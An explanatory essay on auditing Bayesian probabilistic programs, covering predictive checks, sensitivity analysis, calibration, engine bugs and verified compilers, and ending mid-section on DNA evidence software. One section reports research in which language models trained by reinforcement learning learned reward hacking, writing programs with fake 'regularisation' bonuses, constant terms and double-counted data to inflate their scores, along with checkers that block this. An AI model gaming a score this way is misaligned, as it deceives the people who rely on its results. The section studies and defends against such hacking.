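In the pushing program, the check applies to the uniform distributions for Dir and Prox. Only one simulated obstacle in 16 is very far away (Prox = 0), and a quarter have one of the four closest values. Anyone who has watched the 57-millimetre-wide robot drive around its one-metre square could judge whether that is realistic. The check cannot cover the steering, because Lebeltel and colleagues give no priors for the 672 means and standard deviations. Adding priors would make the steering checkable in advance and give the robot a defined response in positions that the recording missed.

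### Simulating data from the fitted program

A posterior predictive check comes after the learning step. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) describes estimation as going from the data to the parameters, and simulation as going from the parameters back to data. The auditor picks a statistic, computes it for the real data and for many simulated data sets, and checks whether the real value is unusual among the simulated ones. In a full Bayesian analysis, each simulation uses a fresh draw of the parameters from the posterior, so the simulated data reflect uncertainty about the parameters. The pushing program stores one mean and one standard deviation per position, so an auditor would simulate from those.

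The Gaussian for the rotation speed assumes a single preferred speed in each situation. A hypothetical example, not taken from the experiments of Lebeltel and colleagues, shows how this assumption could fail. Suppose a teacher uses the same specification to train the robot to avoid obstacles. When an obstacle is close and directly ahead, the teacher turns at +8 half the time and at −8 the other half. Either turn avoids the obstacle. Identification fits a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 8 to these commands. The most likely command is therefore 0, which would send the robot straight into the obstacle.

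Suppose the recording has 40 commands for this position. The table compares them with what the fitted program produces on average. These averages again come from taking the height of the bell curve at each whole number from −10 to +10 and rescaling the heights.

| Statistic for 40 commands | Teacher | Fitted program |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 8 | 5.4 |
| Commands from −3 to +3 | 0 | about 17 |
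| Commands at exactly −8 or +8 | 40 | about 3 |

The means agree because fitting sets them equal, so comparing them tests nothing. Fitting would also make the standard deviations agree if commands were not limited to the range −10 to +10, which cuts off the tails of the bell curve. If the teacher had used gentler turns of +3 and −3, both statistics would match, but the program would still favour driving straight at the obstacle. The auditor needs a statistic that fitting did not set, such as the number of nearly straight commands. The program gives each command a 42 percent chance of lying between −3 and +3, so the chance that none of 40 commands falls in that range is less than one in a billion.

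Ten recorded commands would also be enough, since the chance of no nearly straight command would be about 0.5 percent. With three, that chance would be 20 percent, too high for the auditor to conclude much. The robot's short recording has few or no records for many positions, so the auditor could easily miss the fault in a position the robot seldom visits.

The programmer could fix this by declaring a mixture of two Gaussians. The mixture needs five numbers per position (two means, two standard deviations and a weight), or 1,680 in all, and they must be learned from the same data. The robot could still undo its own turns, because it draws a new command every tenth of a second and no variable records the previous turn. If the obstacle is still dead ahead after the first turn, the next command will reverse that turn half the time. Checking the distribution shows that its shape is wrong, but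 someone still has to test whether a better shape produces better driving.

Auditors often compare the distributions by eye, and the choice of plot can hide the fault. Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* that density plots, which turn data points into a smooth curve, tend to smooth too much. With a smoothing width of 3 or more, the gentler commands at −3 and +3 would merge into one hump that looks much like the fitted Gaussian. Säilynoja and colleagues often prefer a plot of a hundred dots, each representing one percent of the distribution.

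They also propose an automatic test of whether a plotted curve fits the data behind it. For each data point, the test computes the fraction of the area under the curve that lies to the left of that point. If the curve fits, these fractions spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the robot's Gaussian, with the turns at +8 and −8, half the fractions are 0.16 and half are 0.84, so they are not evenly spread.

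Another weakness of posterior predictive checks is that they use the same data to fit the program and to judge it. In a position with a single record, the fitted mean equals that record, so comparing the two cannot reveal a fault. Säilynoja and colleagues mention cross-validation as a remedy, which means fitting the program without some of the data and then comparing its predictions with the part left out. If a position has one record at +8 and one at −8, the program fitted to either will be wrong about the other by 16.

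The builder may also have run the checks already and revised the program until it passed. Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath warn that expanding a model until it fits leads to overfitting, where the model fits chance patterns in one data set. An auditor should therefore ask for data the builder never saw, or make a new recording.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Some assumptions have no effect on the answers a program gives in normal use, so checking those answers will not reveal them. For example, the uniform prior on Prox matters only if the proximity reading fails, when the program uses it to weight an average over the 16 possible distances.

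Suppose that, for some bearing, the robot has learned a mean speed of 8 at the four closest values of Prox and 2 at the other twelve. With equal weights, its average command is (4 × 8 + 12 × 2)/16 = 3.5. If objects at that bearing are in fact close 75 percent of the time, the average should be 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5. The program turns at little more than half the right speed. In general, if w is the probability that the object is close, the average is

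8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6w

and the declared prior amounts to setting w = 0.25. The auditor can read the worst case from this formula. Whatever the true value of w, the average lies between 2 and 8, and if every speed in that range is safe, the prior does no harm. To estimate w, the auditor can count distances in the original recording, because the robot logged Prox while it was learning, even though identification ignored how often each value occurred.

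A calculation of this kind is a sensitivity analysis, and the formula for the answer in terms of one assumption is a sensitivity function. For programs built from tables of probabilities, the function has a simple general form. According to *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (2013), the probability in the answer always depends on a single table entry x as

f(x) = (ax + b) / (cx + d)

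This follows from the question formula, in which the answer is one sum of products divided by another. Each product contains x at most once, so both sums are linear in x. When x changes, the other probabilities in its distribution must also change to keep the total at 1. The theorem assumes that these other probabilities all shrink or grow in proportion. It does not cover the mean of a Gaussian, or a number that the program uses in several factors, such as one in a response curve shared by eight light sensors.

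A medical test shows how the function works. Suppose 1 percent of the people tested have a disease, the test detects 90 percent of cases, and it wrongly flags a fraction x of healthy people. The probability that a person with a positive result has the disease is

P(disease | positive) = 0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99x) = 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.99x)

| False-positive rate | Probability of disease after a positive result | Slope at that rate |
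|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | −25 |
| 5% | 15% | −2.6 |
| 10% | 8% | −0.8 |

The slope is how many percentage points the answer changes per percentage-point rise in the false-positive rate, when the rise is small. Its absolute value is called the sensitivity value. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) calculates sensitivity values of 0.015 and 0.060 for two parameters in a small network with two medical tests, so neither parameter has much effect on its own.

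A slope describes only small changes. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the slope implies that raising the rate by one percentage point would lower the answer by 25 points. The answer actually falls by 16 points, to 31 percent, because the curve flattens quickly. *Evidence-invariant Sensitivity Bounds* (2012) notes that every sensitivity function is either a straight line, like the one for the failed proximity reading, or part of a hyperbola, like this one. On a hyperbola, an error of one percentage point may be serious at one end and trivial at the other, so the auditor should look at the whole function.

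That takes little work, even without access to the formula. Dividing a, b, c and d by the same number leaves f unchanged, so three constants are enough to determine it. *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (2013) suggests finding them by computing the answer for a few values of x and solving the resulting equations. The three answers in the table, before rounding, give f(x) = 1/(1 + 110x). The auditor can then work out that a positive result makes the disease more than 50 percent likely only if the false-positive rate is below 1/110, or about 0.9 percent.

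Repeating the analysis for the other numbers shows which ones need the closest checking. If the false-positive rate is 5 percent, a perfect detection rate would raise the answer only from 15 to 17 percent, while doubling the prevalence to 2 percent would raise it to 27 percent. Errors can also reinforce one another. Raising the prevalence from 1 to 2 percent adds 12 percentage points and lowering the false-positive rate from 5 to 1 percent adds 32, but making both changes adds 49. After varying each number alone, the auditor should vary the influential ones together.

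### Strengthening and weakening the priors

The direct way to check a prior on a learned number is to replace that prior, refit the model and compare the results. Bürkner and Vehtari do this with the sleep data. With a wide prior on the daily increase in reaction time, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 20, the model estimates an increase of 11.3 milliseconds per day. With a standard deviation of 1, the estimate drops to 2.3 milliseconds, and the 95 percent intervals from the two fits do not overlap.

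This is roughly what simple arithmetic predicts. When a Gaussian prior is combined with approximately Gaussian evidence, the posterior mean is an average of the two centres, each weighted by one over its variance. The data alone indicate about 11.4, with a standard error of 1.85. Averaging that with a prior centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1, gives about 2.6. A prior of similar width but with fatter tails, which make large values more probable, gives 8.1. Under both narrow priors, the increase is probably within a millisecond or two of zero, so most of the difference between 2.3 and 8.1 comes from the shape of the tails.

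Refitting a large model for every alternative prior takes time, and the auditor has to think of the alternatives. Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues automate this in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (2021). They raise the prior to a power α close to 1 and rescale it, which strengthens the prior if α is above 1 and weakens it if α is below 1. For a Gaussian prior, this divides the standard deviation by √α and leaves the mean unchanged.

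In one of their examples, the prior is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the estimate from the data is 5 with a standard deviation of 1. The posterior mean is 4.3. Setting α to 2 reduces the prior's standard deviation to 1.8 and moves the posterior mean to 3.8. That shift is more than half the posterior's standard deviation, so the prior clearly affects the result.

The method needs no refitting when the software represents the posterior by a large sample of parameter values, as Stan and PyMC do. It reuses the sample and gives each value θ the weight p(θ)^(α−1), where p is the prior. With α above 1, values that the prior favours count for more. Kallioinen and colleagues apply the same operation to the likelihood, the probability of the data for given parameter values, which imitates having more or fewer observations. They treat a score of 0.05 as a sign of sensitivity. For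 a standard Gaussian posterior, that corresponds to a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles. The two scores together suggest a diagnosis:

| Sensitive to the prior | Sensitive to the likelihood | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The data dominate |
| Yes | Yes | The prior and the data conflict |
| Yes | Little or not at all | The data are weak compared with the prior |

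Kallioinen and colleagues found a conflict between the prior and the data in a model that predicts body fat from 13 measurements, such as age, weight and wrist circumference. They gave all 13 coefficients the same prior, which did not seem unreasonable, and the estimates looked normal. But the wrist coefficient had a sensitivity score of 0.12 for the prior and 0.09 for the likelihood, while no other coefficient scored above 0.03 for the prior. Wrists vary much less than abdomens (variance 0.83 against 102.65), so a wrist coefficient has to be larger to have the same effect, and the shared prior held it too close to zero. When the priors were scaled to each measurement, the wrist estimate moved from −1.45 to −1.86.

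The absence of a warning does not prove that the priors are harmless. Raising a prior to a power cannot move its centre on its own, so the method may miss a prior in the wrong place. It also has no effect on uniform priors. Each value of Prox has probability 1/16, and raising every 1/16 to the same power and rescaling gives 1/16 again. Power-scaling would therefore show no sensitivity to the assumption that changes the robot's average command from 6.5 to 3.5. Kallioinen and colleagues also warn against adjusting priors until the warnings stop, since a prior based on real knowledge may rightly conflict with a small data set.

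### When several settings fit equally well

A program may pass every predictive check and still contain learned numbers that nobody should interpret. Suppose a light sensor's reading equals the brightness of a lamp multiplied by the sensor's gain. A brightness of 100 and a gain of 2 predict a reading of 200, and so do a brightness of 200 and a gain of 1. More readings would determine the product more precisely, but not the brightness or the gain. Statisticians call such parameters unidentifiable. If the program learns a gain of 2, that value comes from the prior or from where the fitting software started.

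Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath show that a sound model can have this problem when data are scarce. In their example, researchers tested four doses of a toxin on 20 rats, five per dose, and 0, 1, 3 and 5 rats died at the respective doses. They fit an S-shaped curve whose parameter b sets how steeply the risk of death rises with the logarithm of the dose, then refit the model to data simulated from that curve. In one simulation, the deaths were 0, 0, 3 and 5, and the estimate of b was about 95,000, compared with 10.5 for the real data.

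The reason is that only one simulated dose had both deaths and survivors, so any sufficiently steep curve through that point fits the other three doses almost perfectly. For instance, slopes of 50 and 50,000 give practically the same probabilities at all four doses, so a predictive check on those doses cannot distinguish them. But at a log dose of −0.10, between two of the doses tested, the slope of 50 predicts a death rate of 11 percent and the slope of 50,000 predicts 0.

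Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath stabilise the estimates with weak priors that keep the slope, b, within plausible limits. On the real data, these priors lower the estimate of b from 10.5 to 6.4. The dose that kills half the rats, computed from the averages of the two parameters, hardly changes. It is about 890 milligrams per millilitre without the priors and 910 with them. For a regulator who needs only that dose, the uncertainty about b is unimportant. Kallioinen and colleagues likewise suggest testing the sensitivity of predictions when the parameters are hard to interpret.

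Even parameters that the data do determine may not mean what their names suggest. Vehtari and Gelman (2024), in *Posterior predictive checking*, reanalyse an experiment from the 1950s in which 30 dogs each had 25 chances to jump out of a cage before an electric shock. The original model gives the probability of a shock as

P(shock) = a^(number of past shocks) × b^(number of past escapes)

A smaller a means that dogs learn more from each shock, and a smaller b means that they learn more from each escape. The fitted values clearly differ, but this does not show that the real dogs learned differently from shocks and escapes. Vehtari and Gelman simulated dogs from another model, in which the chance of a shock depends on the trial number, with no distinction between past shocks and escapes. When they fitted the original model to these simulated dogs, a and b differed again.

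Power-scaling had given no warning about a version of the original model with separate parameters for each dog. The data were also not enough to determine which model was right. That version was slightly worse than its rival at predicting left-out trials but slightly better at predicting later trials from earlier ones. Neither difference was much larger than its standard error. Vehtari and Gelman conclude that visual predictive checks are not enough to distinguish some plausible models. An auditor who wants to interpret a parameter can repeat their test by simulating data from a rival model without the supposed effect and checking whether the effect still appears.

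The learned numbers in the pushing program are easier to read, because each mean is the average command recorded in one position. But an average may not match any command the teacher gave. In the constructed case of the obstacle dead ahead, the data determine the mean of 0 exactly, though the teacher never gave that command.

### Conditions that the data do not cover

Every comparison with past data depends on the conditions under which the data were collected. Suppose the disease program uses a prevalence of 1 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent, and predicts that 15 percent of people with positive results have the disease. A clinic checks this prediction against its own records and finds it correct. A specialist hospital where 10 percent of patients have the disease then adopts the program. At the hospital, the correct figure is 67 percent, but the program still returns 15 percent.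 The clinic's check was sound, but it didn't test the program at the hospital's higher prevalence.

Sensitivity analysis can help because it lets the auditor try conditions that have not yet occurred. The prevalence is a number in the program, so the auditor can set it to 10 percent and compute the new answer before any patient arrives. This works only if the rest of the program still holds. If the hospital's patients have more advanced disease, the test may detect more than 90 percent of cases, and the auditor would have to change the detection rate too. More generally, Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath note that predictions beyond the range of the data need further assumptions, such as the shape of a curve outside that range.

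An auditor cannot do this calculation when the program has no variable for the condition that changed. Lebeltel and colleagues report that the robot could also push objects that differed in characteristics such as weight and colour, within certain limits, but this is evidence about the objects they tried. To find out how much heavier an object could be before the robot fails, an auditor would have to test the robot with heavier objects, because the program has no number for weight to change.

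## Checking that the program computes what its text appears to say

The checks so far assume that the software computes the answers its specification defines. Even when the specification is sound, the inference engine may compute the wrong answer. The program may also read like a probability model but contain terms that belong to no such model. This second failure is a particular risk when developers reward an AI system for the scores of the programs it writes.

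### Why most answers are approximate

With 40 two-valued unknowns, the sum in the question formula has about a trillion terms. Adding them in a well-chosen order often saves most of the work, but no known method is fast for every program. Dutta, Legunsen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Testing Probabilistic Programming Systems* that exact inference is #P-hard even when all the variables are discrete, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in the class NP.

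Stan and PyMC usually approximate the answer by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the possible values of the unknowns. In a simple version, the engine proposes a small random move and compares the joint probability of the data and the unknowns at the current and proposed points. If the new point is more probable, the engine moves there. If it is half as probable, the engine moves there half the time and otherwise stays put. The normalising constant Z, the sum that is hard to compute, cancels when one probability is divided by the other. Over a long walk, the share of time spent in each region approaches that region's posterior probability.

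It is hard to know how long a walk has to be. Tassarotti and Tristan (2023), in *Verified Density Compilation for a Probabilistic Programming Language*, note that a user who suspects an error has trouble telling a bug from a walk that needs more steps. Their example is a bug in Stan versions 2.10 to 2.13 that slightly biased the results of almost every program and went unnoticed for more than six months.

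### Simulation-based calibration

An obvious test is to choose a true value, simulate data from it, and see whether the program recovers it. A single trial of this kind can mislead. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, consider an unknown μ with a Gaussian prior (mean 0, variance 1) and one measurement of it with Gaussian error, also of variance 1. Suppose that μ is really 0 and the measurement happens to be 2.1. A correct program returns a posterior with mean 1.05 and standard deviation 0.71, so the truth is 1.5 standard deviations away. A program that wrongly uses 10 for both variances returns the same mean with a standard deviation of 2.24. The truth is then only half a standard deviation away, and the faulty program looks better. (The paper gives the two standard deviations as 0.5 and 5, which is a slip,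 but the point survives the correction.)

Talts and colleagues therefore repeat the trial with many true values drawn from the prior. For one unknown, the procedure is:

1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set from that value.
3. Run the program on the data set and take, say, nine draws from its posterior.
4. Count how many of the nine draws are below the true value. This count is the rank, from 0 to 9.

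If the program is correct, the true value and the nine draws all come from the same distribution once the data are known, so the true value is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions. In 1,000 repetitions, each rank should occur about 100 times, and 99 percent of the counts should lie between about 76 and 124. With the faulty program above, ranks 0 and 9 would each occur only about 9 times, because its posteriors are so wide that the true value nearly always falls near the middle.

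The pattern of ranks helps identify the fault. A hump in the middle means the posteriors are too wide, peaks at both ends usually mean they are too narrow, and a slope means they are shifted to one side. Successive draws from a random walk resemble one another, which also produces peaks at the ends, so the auditor has to keep only draws far enough apart to be nearly independent.

*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as a comparison between two implementations of one model: a generator that simulates data and a program that draws inferences from those data. This suits an audit well, because an auditor who writes the generator from the published specification, without looking at the builder's code, can test whether the code matches the text. A failure does not show whether the generator, the program or the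 engine is at fault. If the auditor uses the builder's generator instead, the comparison will miss any mistake that the generator shares with the program.

### What calibration misses

This procedure takes all its data from the model, so it cannot detect a false model. A robot program that assumes one preferred speed per position would pass, because every simulated driver would have one preferred speed per position. Talts et al. and Modrák et al. both recommend combining calibration with posterior predictive checks on real data.

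The original version also could not detect a program that ignores the data and returns the prior. The true value was drawn from the prior too, so its rank among the program's draws is uniform and the program passes. Modrák and colleagues show that this happens because only the parameters are ranked, although many researchers had thought it was an inherent limit of the method. They propose ranking quantities that also depend on the data, and find the likelihood of the data especially useful.

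In the one-measurement example, the true μ produced the measurement, so it tends to lie closer to the measurement than an unrelated draw from the prior does. If the program returns the prior, the true value has a higher likelihood than one of the program's draws about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a correct program. A few hundred repetitions would easily reveal the difference.

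Ranking one parameter at a time can miss other problems. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) reports uniform ranks for each parameter of its model in 999 simulations, which is strong evidence against a wide range of coding and sampling errors. But the ranks did not reveal that the data only weakly determined two of the parameters jointly. An engine can represent such uncertainty correctly, as with the lamp's brightness and the sensor's gain, so a program can pass calibration even when its estimates of individual parameters are not meaningful.

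Calibration also tests the program on data sets typical of the prior, which may look nothing like the real one. With the mistaken prior in the sleep study, it would mostly test the program on impossible reaction times. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the inference around the observed data instead. As *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* describes it, the procedure draws the true values from the posterior for the real data and simulates a new data set from each. It then runs the program on the real and simulated data together and computes the ranks as before. An auditor judging one particular result will usually care more about this version.

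### Bugs in the engines and in the models

Dutta and colleagues made the first systematic study of bugs in probabilistic programming systems. They searched the change histories of Stan, Edward and Pyro and found 118 fixes related to probabilistic inference. Of these, 38 involved the dimensions or limits of the inputs, 35 the accuracy of algorithms, 26 the translation between languages and 19 general numerical problems. The accuracy bugs are the most worrying for an auditor, because they produced wrong results that looked plausible. Some came from formulas with missing terms, and one from counting certain variables twice.

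They then built a tool, ProbFuzz, that generates small programs with matching data, runs them on several systems and looks for crashes and disagreements. In one generated program, every value of y is exactly 7 times the value of x, so the estimated slope should be about 7. Edward, Pyro and an older system, BUGS, gave this answer. Stan's estimate was close to 1, near the mean of the slope's prior, about 1.1. ProbFuzz found 67 previously unknown bugs, and by publication developers had accepted 51 of the researchers' fixes, including some for PyTorch and TensorFlow, the libraries underneath Pyro and Edward. These systems have changed a lot since 2018, so the counts don't indicate how reliable they are now. An auditor can still use the method by running the same specification on two independent engines. A follow-up by Dutta, Zhang and colleagues, *Storm*, cuts failing programs down to smaller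 ones to help developers find the fault.

Testing the engine does not test the models people write for it. In *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow*, Jarma, Dall and colleagues (2026) warn that ordinary coding errors can give a wrong posterior with a plausible mean and no crash. Coding errors have also turned up in software used to interpret DNA evidence. Jarma, Dall and colleagues turned 17 checks from the textbook *Statistical Rethinking* into automatic tests and tried them on 59 PyMC models. One test measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior, which would catch a program that ignores its data. Another converts the prior to the scale of the outcome, as in the reaction-time example. Even the short model that introduces their paper, a classic method for estimating the number of organisms in a liquid, contains a small bug of the kind the second test looks for.

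Because these tests use random draws, 14 of the 17 checks could pass on one run and fail on the next, but in practice the vast majority of tests gave stable results. Jarma and colleagues also tried mutation testing, a standard method that makes small changes to the code and counts how many the tests catch. The standard changes did not resemble the faults that the 17 checks look for, so a builder's good mutation score should not reassure an auditor.

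### Proving that the compiler is correct

A proof can cover every program that a compiler accepts, not just the ones somebody tested. Tassarotti and Tristan built ProbCompCert, a compiler for part of the Stan language. They used the proof assistant Coq, which checks every step of a proof, to prove that three of the compiler's steps preserve the distribution a program defines.

One of these steps changes the scale of a parameter. A coin's probability of heads, p, must lie between 0 and 1, but the random walk is simpler without those limits, so the compiler replaces p with 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x can be any number. Equal steps in x produce unequal steps in p, so the compiler must also multiply the density by p(1 − p).

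Suppose a compiler left out this correction, and a coin with a uniform prior on p came up heads twice in ten flips. The correct posterior mean is 3/12, or 0.25, but the program would return 2/10, or 0.20. The error would be easy to miss because 0.20 is the share of heads observed.

Another step drops constants such as the 1/√(2π) in the Gaussian formula, because the random walk uses only ratios, in which they usually cancel. Stan's reference manual claimed that Stan's own way of dropping them never changes the sampling behaviour. While working on the proof, Tassarotti and Tristan found that this is false if the number of dropped constants depends on a parameter. For example, a program might evaluate one Gaussian term for some parameter values and two for others. Dropping the constants would make the values with two terms √(2π), or about 2.5, times too probable relative to those with one.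 Stan's developers confirmed the counterexamples.

Tassarotti and Tristan's proof does not cover the code that reads the program, the part that proposes moves or the loop that carries out the random walk. They also assume that the computer does exact arithmetic, which they acknowledge is untrue, so the proof does not account for rounding errors. *Formally Verified Samplers From Probabilistic Programs With Loops and Conditioning* (2022) presents another verified compiler, Zar, which reduces each program to a scheme of fair coin flips and comes with a proof that the resulting sampler is correct. But Zar handles only discrete distributions, so it could not run a model with Gaussian terms. An auditor should therefore check which steps a verified compiler's proof covers.

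### When a program is written for its score

Language models can now write small probabilistic programs, and developers can train them to write better ones by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. A natural score is the marginal likelihood, the probability that a program assigns to the data after summing over its unknowns. In a valid probability model, the probabilities of all possible data sets sum to 1, so the model can give more probability to the data that occurred only by giving less to data that did not. Such a model can therefore get a high score only by predicting well.

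In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) define likelihood hacking as writing a program whose probabilities do not sum to 1 over all possible data. Stan, PyMC and similar languages do not enforce this sum.

The simplest way to break the total is to count an observation twice. Suppose a program gives a measurement y a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. Its density has a total area of 1. If the program observes y a second time, it multiplies the density by itself, and the area becomes

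∫ N(y; μ, σ)² dy = 1 / (2σ√π)

For σ = 0.1, this is 1/(0.2 × 1.772), or 2.82.

| Standard deviation | Total, counted once | Total, counted twice | Highest density, counted once | Highest density, counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.82 | 3.99 | 15.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

With σ = 0.1, double counting multiplies the score of a well-predicted measurement by four without improving the prediction. With σ = 1, it lowers the score. For a yes-or-no outcome, it can never raise the score, since squaring a probability cannot make it larger. Likelihood hacking therefore does not always raise the score, but a system trained on the score will be rewarded when it does.

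### What the trained model wrote

Karwowski and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, to write PyMC programs that explain three coin flips. At each step, the model produced about 800 programs, 160 for each of five prompts, and each program's reward was the logarithm of its marginal likelihood. The instructions allowed the command `pm.Potential`, which adds any number the programmer chooses to the logarithm of the joint probability. It has legitimate uses, such as expressing an unusual prior.

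Three flips have only eight possible results, so the researchers could add up a program's probabilities over all eight. They did this every five steps for a sample of 5 to 10 programs. In both training runs, a wrong total appeared by step 5, in one of the eight programs checked.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 29 | 28 |
| Valid programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Programs using `pm.Potential` | 804 (4.6%) | 606 (3.6%) |
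| Programs with a positive reward | 64 | 42 |
| Programs at the maximum reward, 20 | 5 | 12 |

The reward here is the logarithm of a probability, which cannot exceed 1, so a positive reward proves hacking. A correct program with a uniform prior on the coin's bias gives three heads a probability of 1/4, for a reward of −1.4. A reward of 20 corresponds to a "probability" of about 485 million.

An auditor who skimmed the labels could easily mistake some of the added terms for ordinary modelling choices. One program labelled a term "regularisation", the usual word for a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values. The term was −10 × log(|p − 0.5| + 0.000001), where p is the probability of heads. It adds 23 to the log score when p is 0.4 and 138 when p is 0.5, a huge bonus that has nothing to do with the flips. Another program added a constant of about 9.2, which multiplies the probability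 of every possible result by 10,000.

A different exploit used the outcome to set the parameter that predicts it. Read literally, the program sets p to 1 after heads and to 0 after tails. Each of the eight possible results then has probability 1, so the probabilities sum to 8 instead of 1.

The experiment is clear evidence that a score of this kind rewards false models, but weaker evidence about how much training increases hacking. For comparison, Karwowski and colleagues report an exploit rate of 0.79 percent in untrained models, but that figure pools seven models other than Qwen3-4B, with rates from 0 to 2 percent. One of the exploits in their catalogue comes from step 0, so the model could apparently write such programs before training changed it. Positive rewards also remained rare, at 106 of about 34,600 valid programs.

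In a second experiment, the researchers trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to write Stan programs that fit a straight line. One of its programs added the squared prediction errors to the score, so worse predictions scored higher. That program earned a reward of 1,842, while the average was −2.9. But the increase in hacking over the run was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the model ended up producing mostly copies of a few correct programs. At least one prompt also included an example that scored the same data twice, so the model did not have to discover double counting itself.

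### Three rules that keep the total at 1

Karwowski and colleagues define a restricted language in which likelihood hacking is impossible. It has three rules:

| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The program must observe each data point exactly once, and cannot use it for anything else before that. | Double counting, ignoring data, and setting a parameter from the outcome it predicts |
| The program cannot add free terms to the score. | Constant bonuses and false "regularisation" |
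| The program cannot add two densities together. | Distributions with a total other than 1 |

The third rule still allows mixtures, which average two distributions with weights that sum to 1. Once the program has observed a data point, it can use the value freely, for instance to predict the next one.

The proof that these rules work is by induction on the structure of the program. With two data points, the program's score is q(y₁) × q(y₂ | y₁). The rules allow only proper distributions, so for any y₁, the total of q(y₂ | y₁) over all values of y₂ is 1. The total score over both data points is therefore the total of q(y₁), which is also 1. The same argument extends to longer programs, one data point at a time. If a program chooses between two branches, both must observe the same data points, so the overall total is a weighted average of two totals that are each 1.

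The product formula of a Bayesian program has the same structure. Each variable appears exactly once to the left of a conditioning bar, and each factor is a distribution. A specification in this form therefore meets the rules as long as all its distributions are proper. A program in a general language, however, can break the rules without looking unusual.

For a program that obeys the rules, the average score on new data equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the program's distribution is from the true one, so the average can rise only if the program describes the data better. The coin-flip experiment, however, rewarded programs on their training data, where even a properly normalised program can score well by overfitting.

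### How well the checkers work

Karwowski and colleagues built two checkers based on these rules. SafePyMC inspects a PyMC model before inference and rejects it if it contains a `pm.Potential` term, a custom density or an observation that is not tied to the supplied data. It rejected all 20 exploits in a test set and accepted an honest coin-flip program. The researchers had chosen the 20 from the highest-scoring programs, and banning `pm.Potential` was enough to stop them all, so an auditor can learn little from the result about other kinds of exploit. An auditor also cannot tell from a single honest program how often the checker rejects good models.

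In a larger test on 37,339 valid programs, SafePyMC rejected all 116 that had a positive reward. It still cannot be complete, because Python code can alter a model while it is running. Stan's more restrictive syntax allows stronger guarantees. The second checker, SafeStan, works inside the Stan compiler and examines the program's text. In one training run, the researchers translated the PyMC programs to Stan and penalised eight of 4,800. Five of these penalties came from a crude preliminary filter that had found `pm.Potential` in a comment, where it does nothing.

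The researchers also compared training runs with and without such filters, one of which was a language model acting as a judge. They again added up each program's probabilities over all eight results, and found wrong totals in 11 of 961 sampled programs from six unfiltered runs and in none of 638 from three filtered runs.

Restrictions are useful only if people can still write the models they need. Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 Stan models and had a language model try to translate each into SafeStan. It labelled 315 as needing no change and 406 as needing only minor changes, which makes 62 percent compatible. The researchers ran the original and translated versions of these models and checked that the results matched. They project that the share would rise to 79.5 percent with a built-in command for mixtures and with proper priors in place of improper ones. An improper prior, such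 as a flat distribution over all numbers, has no finite total.

When models are scored by marginal likelihood, the width chosen for a proper prior that replaces an improper one can affect which model scores best. Once a prior is much wider than the range of values the data support, making it ten times wider hardly changes the estimates but cuts the marginal likelihood to about a tenth. An auditor can test for this effect by varying the width and comparing the scores again.

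### False models and numerical failures

A normalised model can still be wrong. Suppose a program models every coin flip as independent, with a 90 percent chance of heads. It gives three heads a probability of 0.729 and three tails a probability of 0.001. The probabilities of the eight possible outcomes add up to 1, so the program satisfies all three rules even if the real coins are fair. The rules guarantee that the score measures prediction, but the auditor still has to check the model's assumptions against data.

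The guarantee also assumes that the software computes the score correctly. Karwowski and colleagues say that their type-checking cannot rule out numerical failures such as overflow, where a number is too large for the computer to store. They also warn that approximate inference opens new ways to cheat, because a program might earn a high score by causing an error in the engine's estimate. An auditor can expose such an error in a three-flip model by calculating all eight probabilities exactly. With 100 flips, there are about 10³⁰ possible results, too many to list, so the auditor has to rely on the rules to check the total and on separate tests of the engine to check the score.

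## What happened when DNA software was examined for court

Crime laboratories use explicit probability models to interpret DNA, and defendants have strong reasons to question the results. Two of the main programs are STRmix, developed by public institutes in New Zealand and South Australia, and TrueAllele, sold by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics. Opposing experts, judges and rival developers have tried many of the checks described so far on such software, often with only partial access.

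### The model behind the evidence

Laboratories examine about twenty places on the genome, called loci, where a short stretch of DNA repeats a number of times that varies between people. Everyone has two versions, or alleles, at each locus, which together form the person's genotype there. The laboratory copies the DNA many times and plots each allele it detects as a peak, whose height reflects the amount of DNA. If a bloodstain comes from one person, an analyst can usually read the genotype from the peaks. But a swab from a gun may carry DNA from several people, and their peaks overlap.

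The software compares two hypotheses. Either the suspect is among the people who left the DNA, or all of it came from unknown people unrelated to the suspect. The result is a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(peaks | suspect contributed) / P(peaks | suspect did not contribute)

A ratio above 1 is evidence that the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 is evidence that the suspect did not. Since nobody knows the other contributors' genotypes, the program sums over the possibilities, just as a Bayesian program sums over its unknown variables:

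P(peaks | hypothesis) = Σ P(peaks | genotypes) × P(genotypes | hypothesis)

The main assumptions are in five parts of the model:

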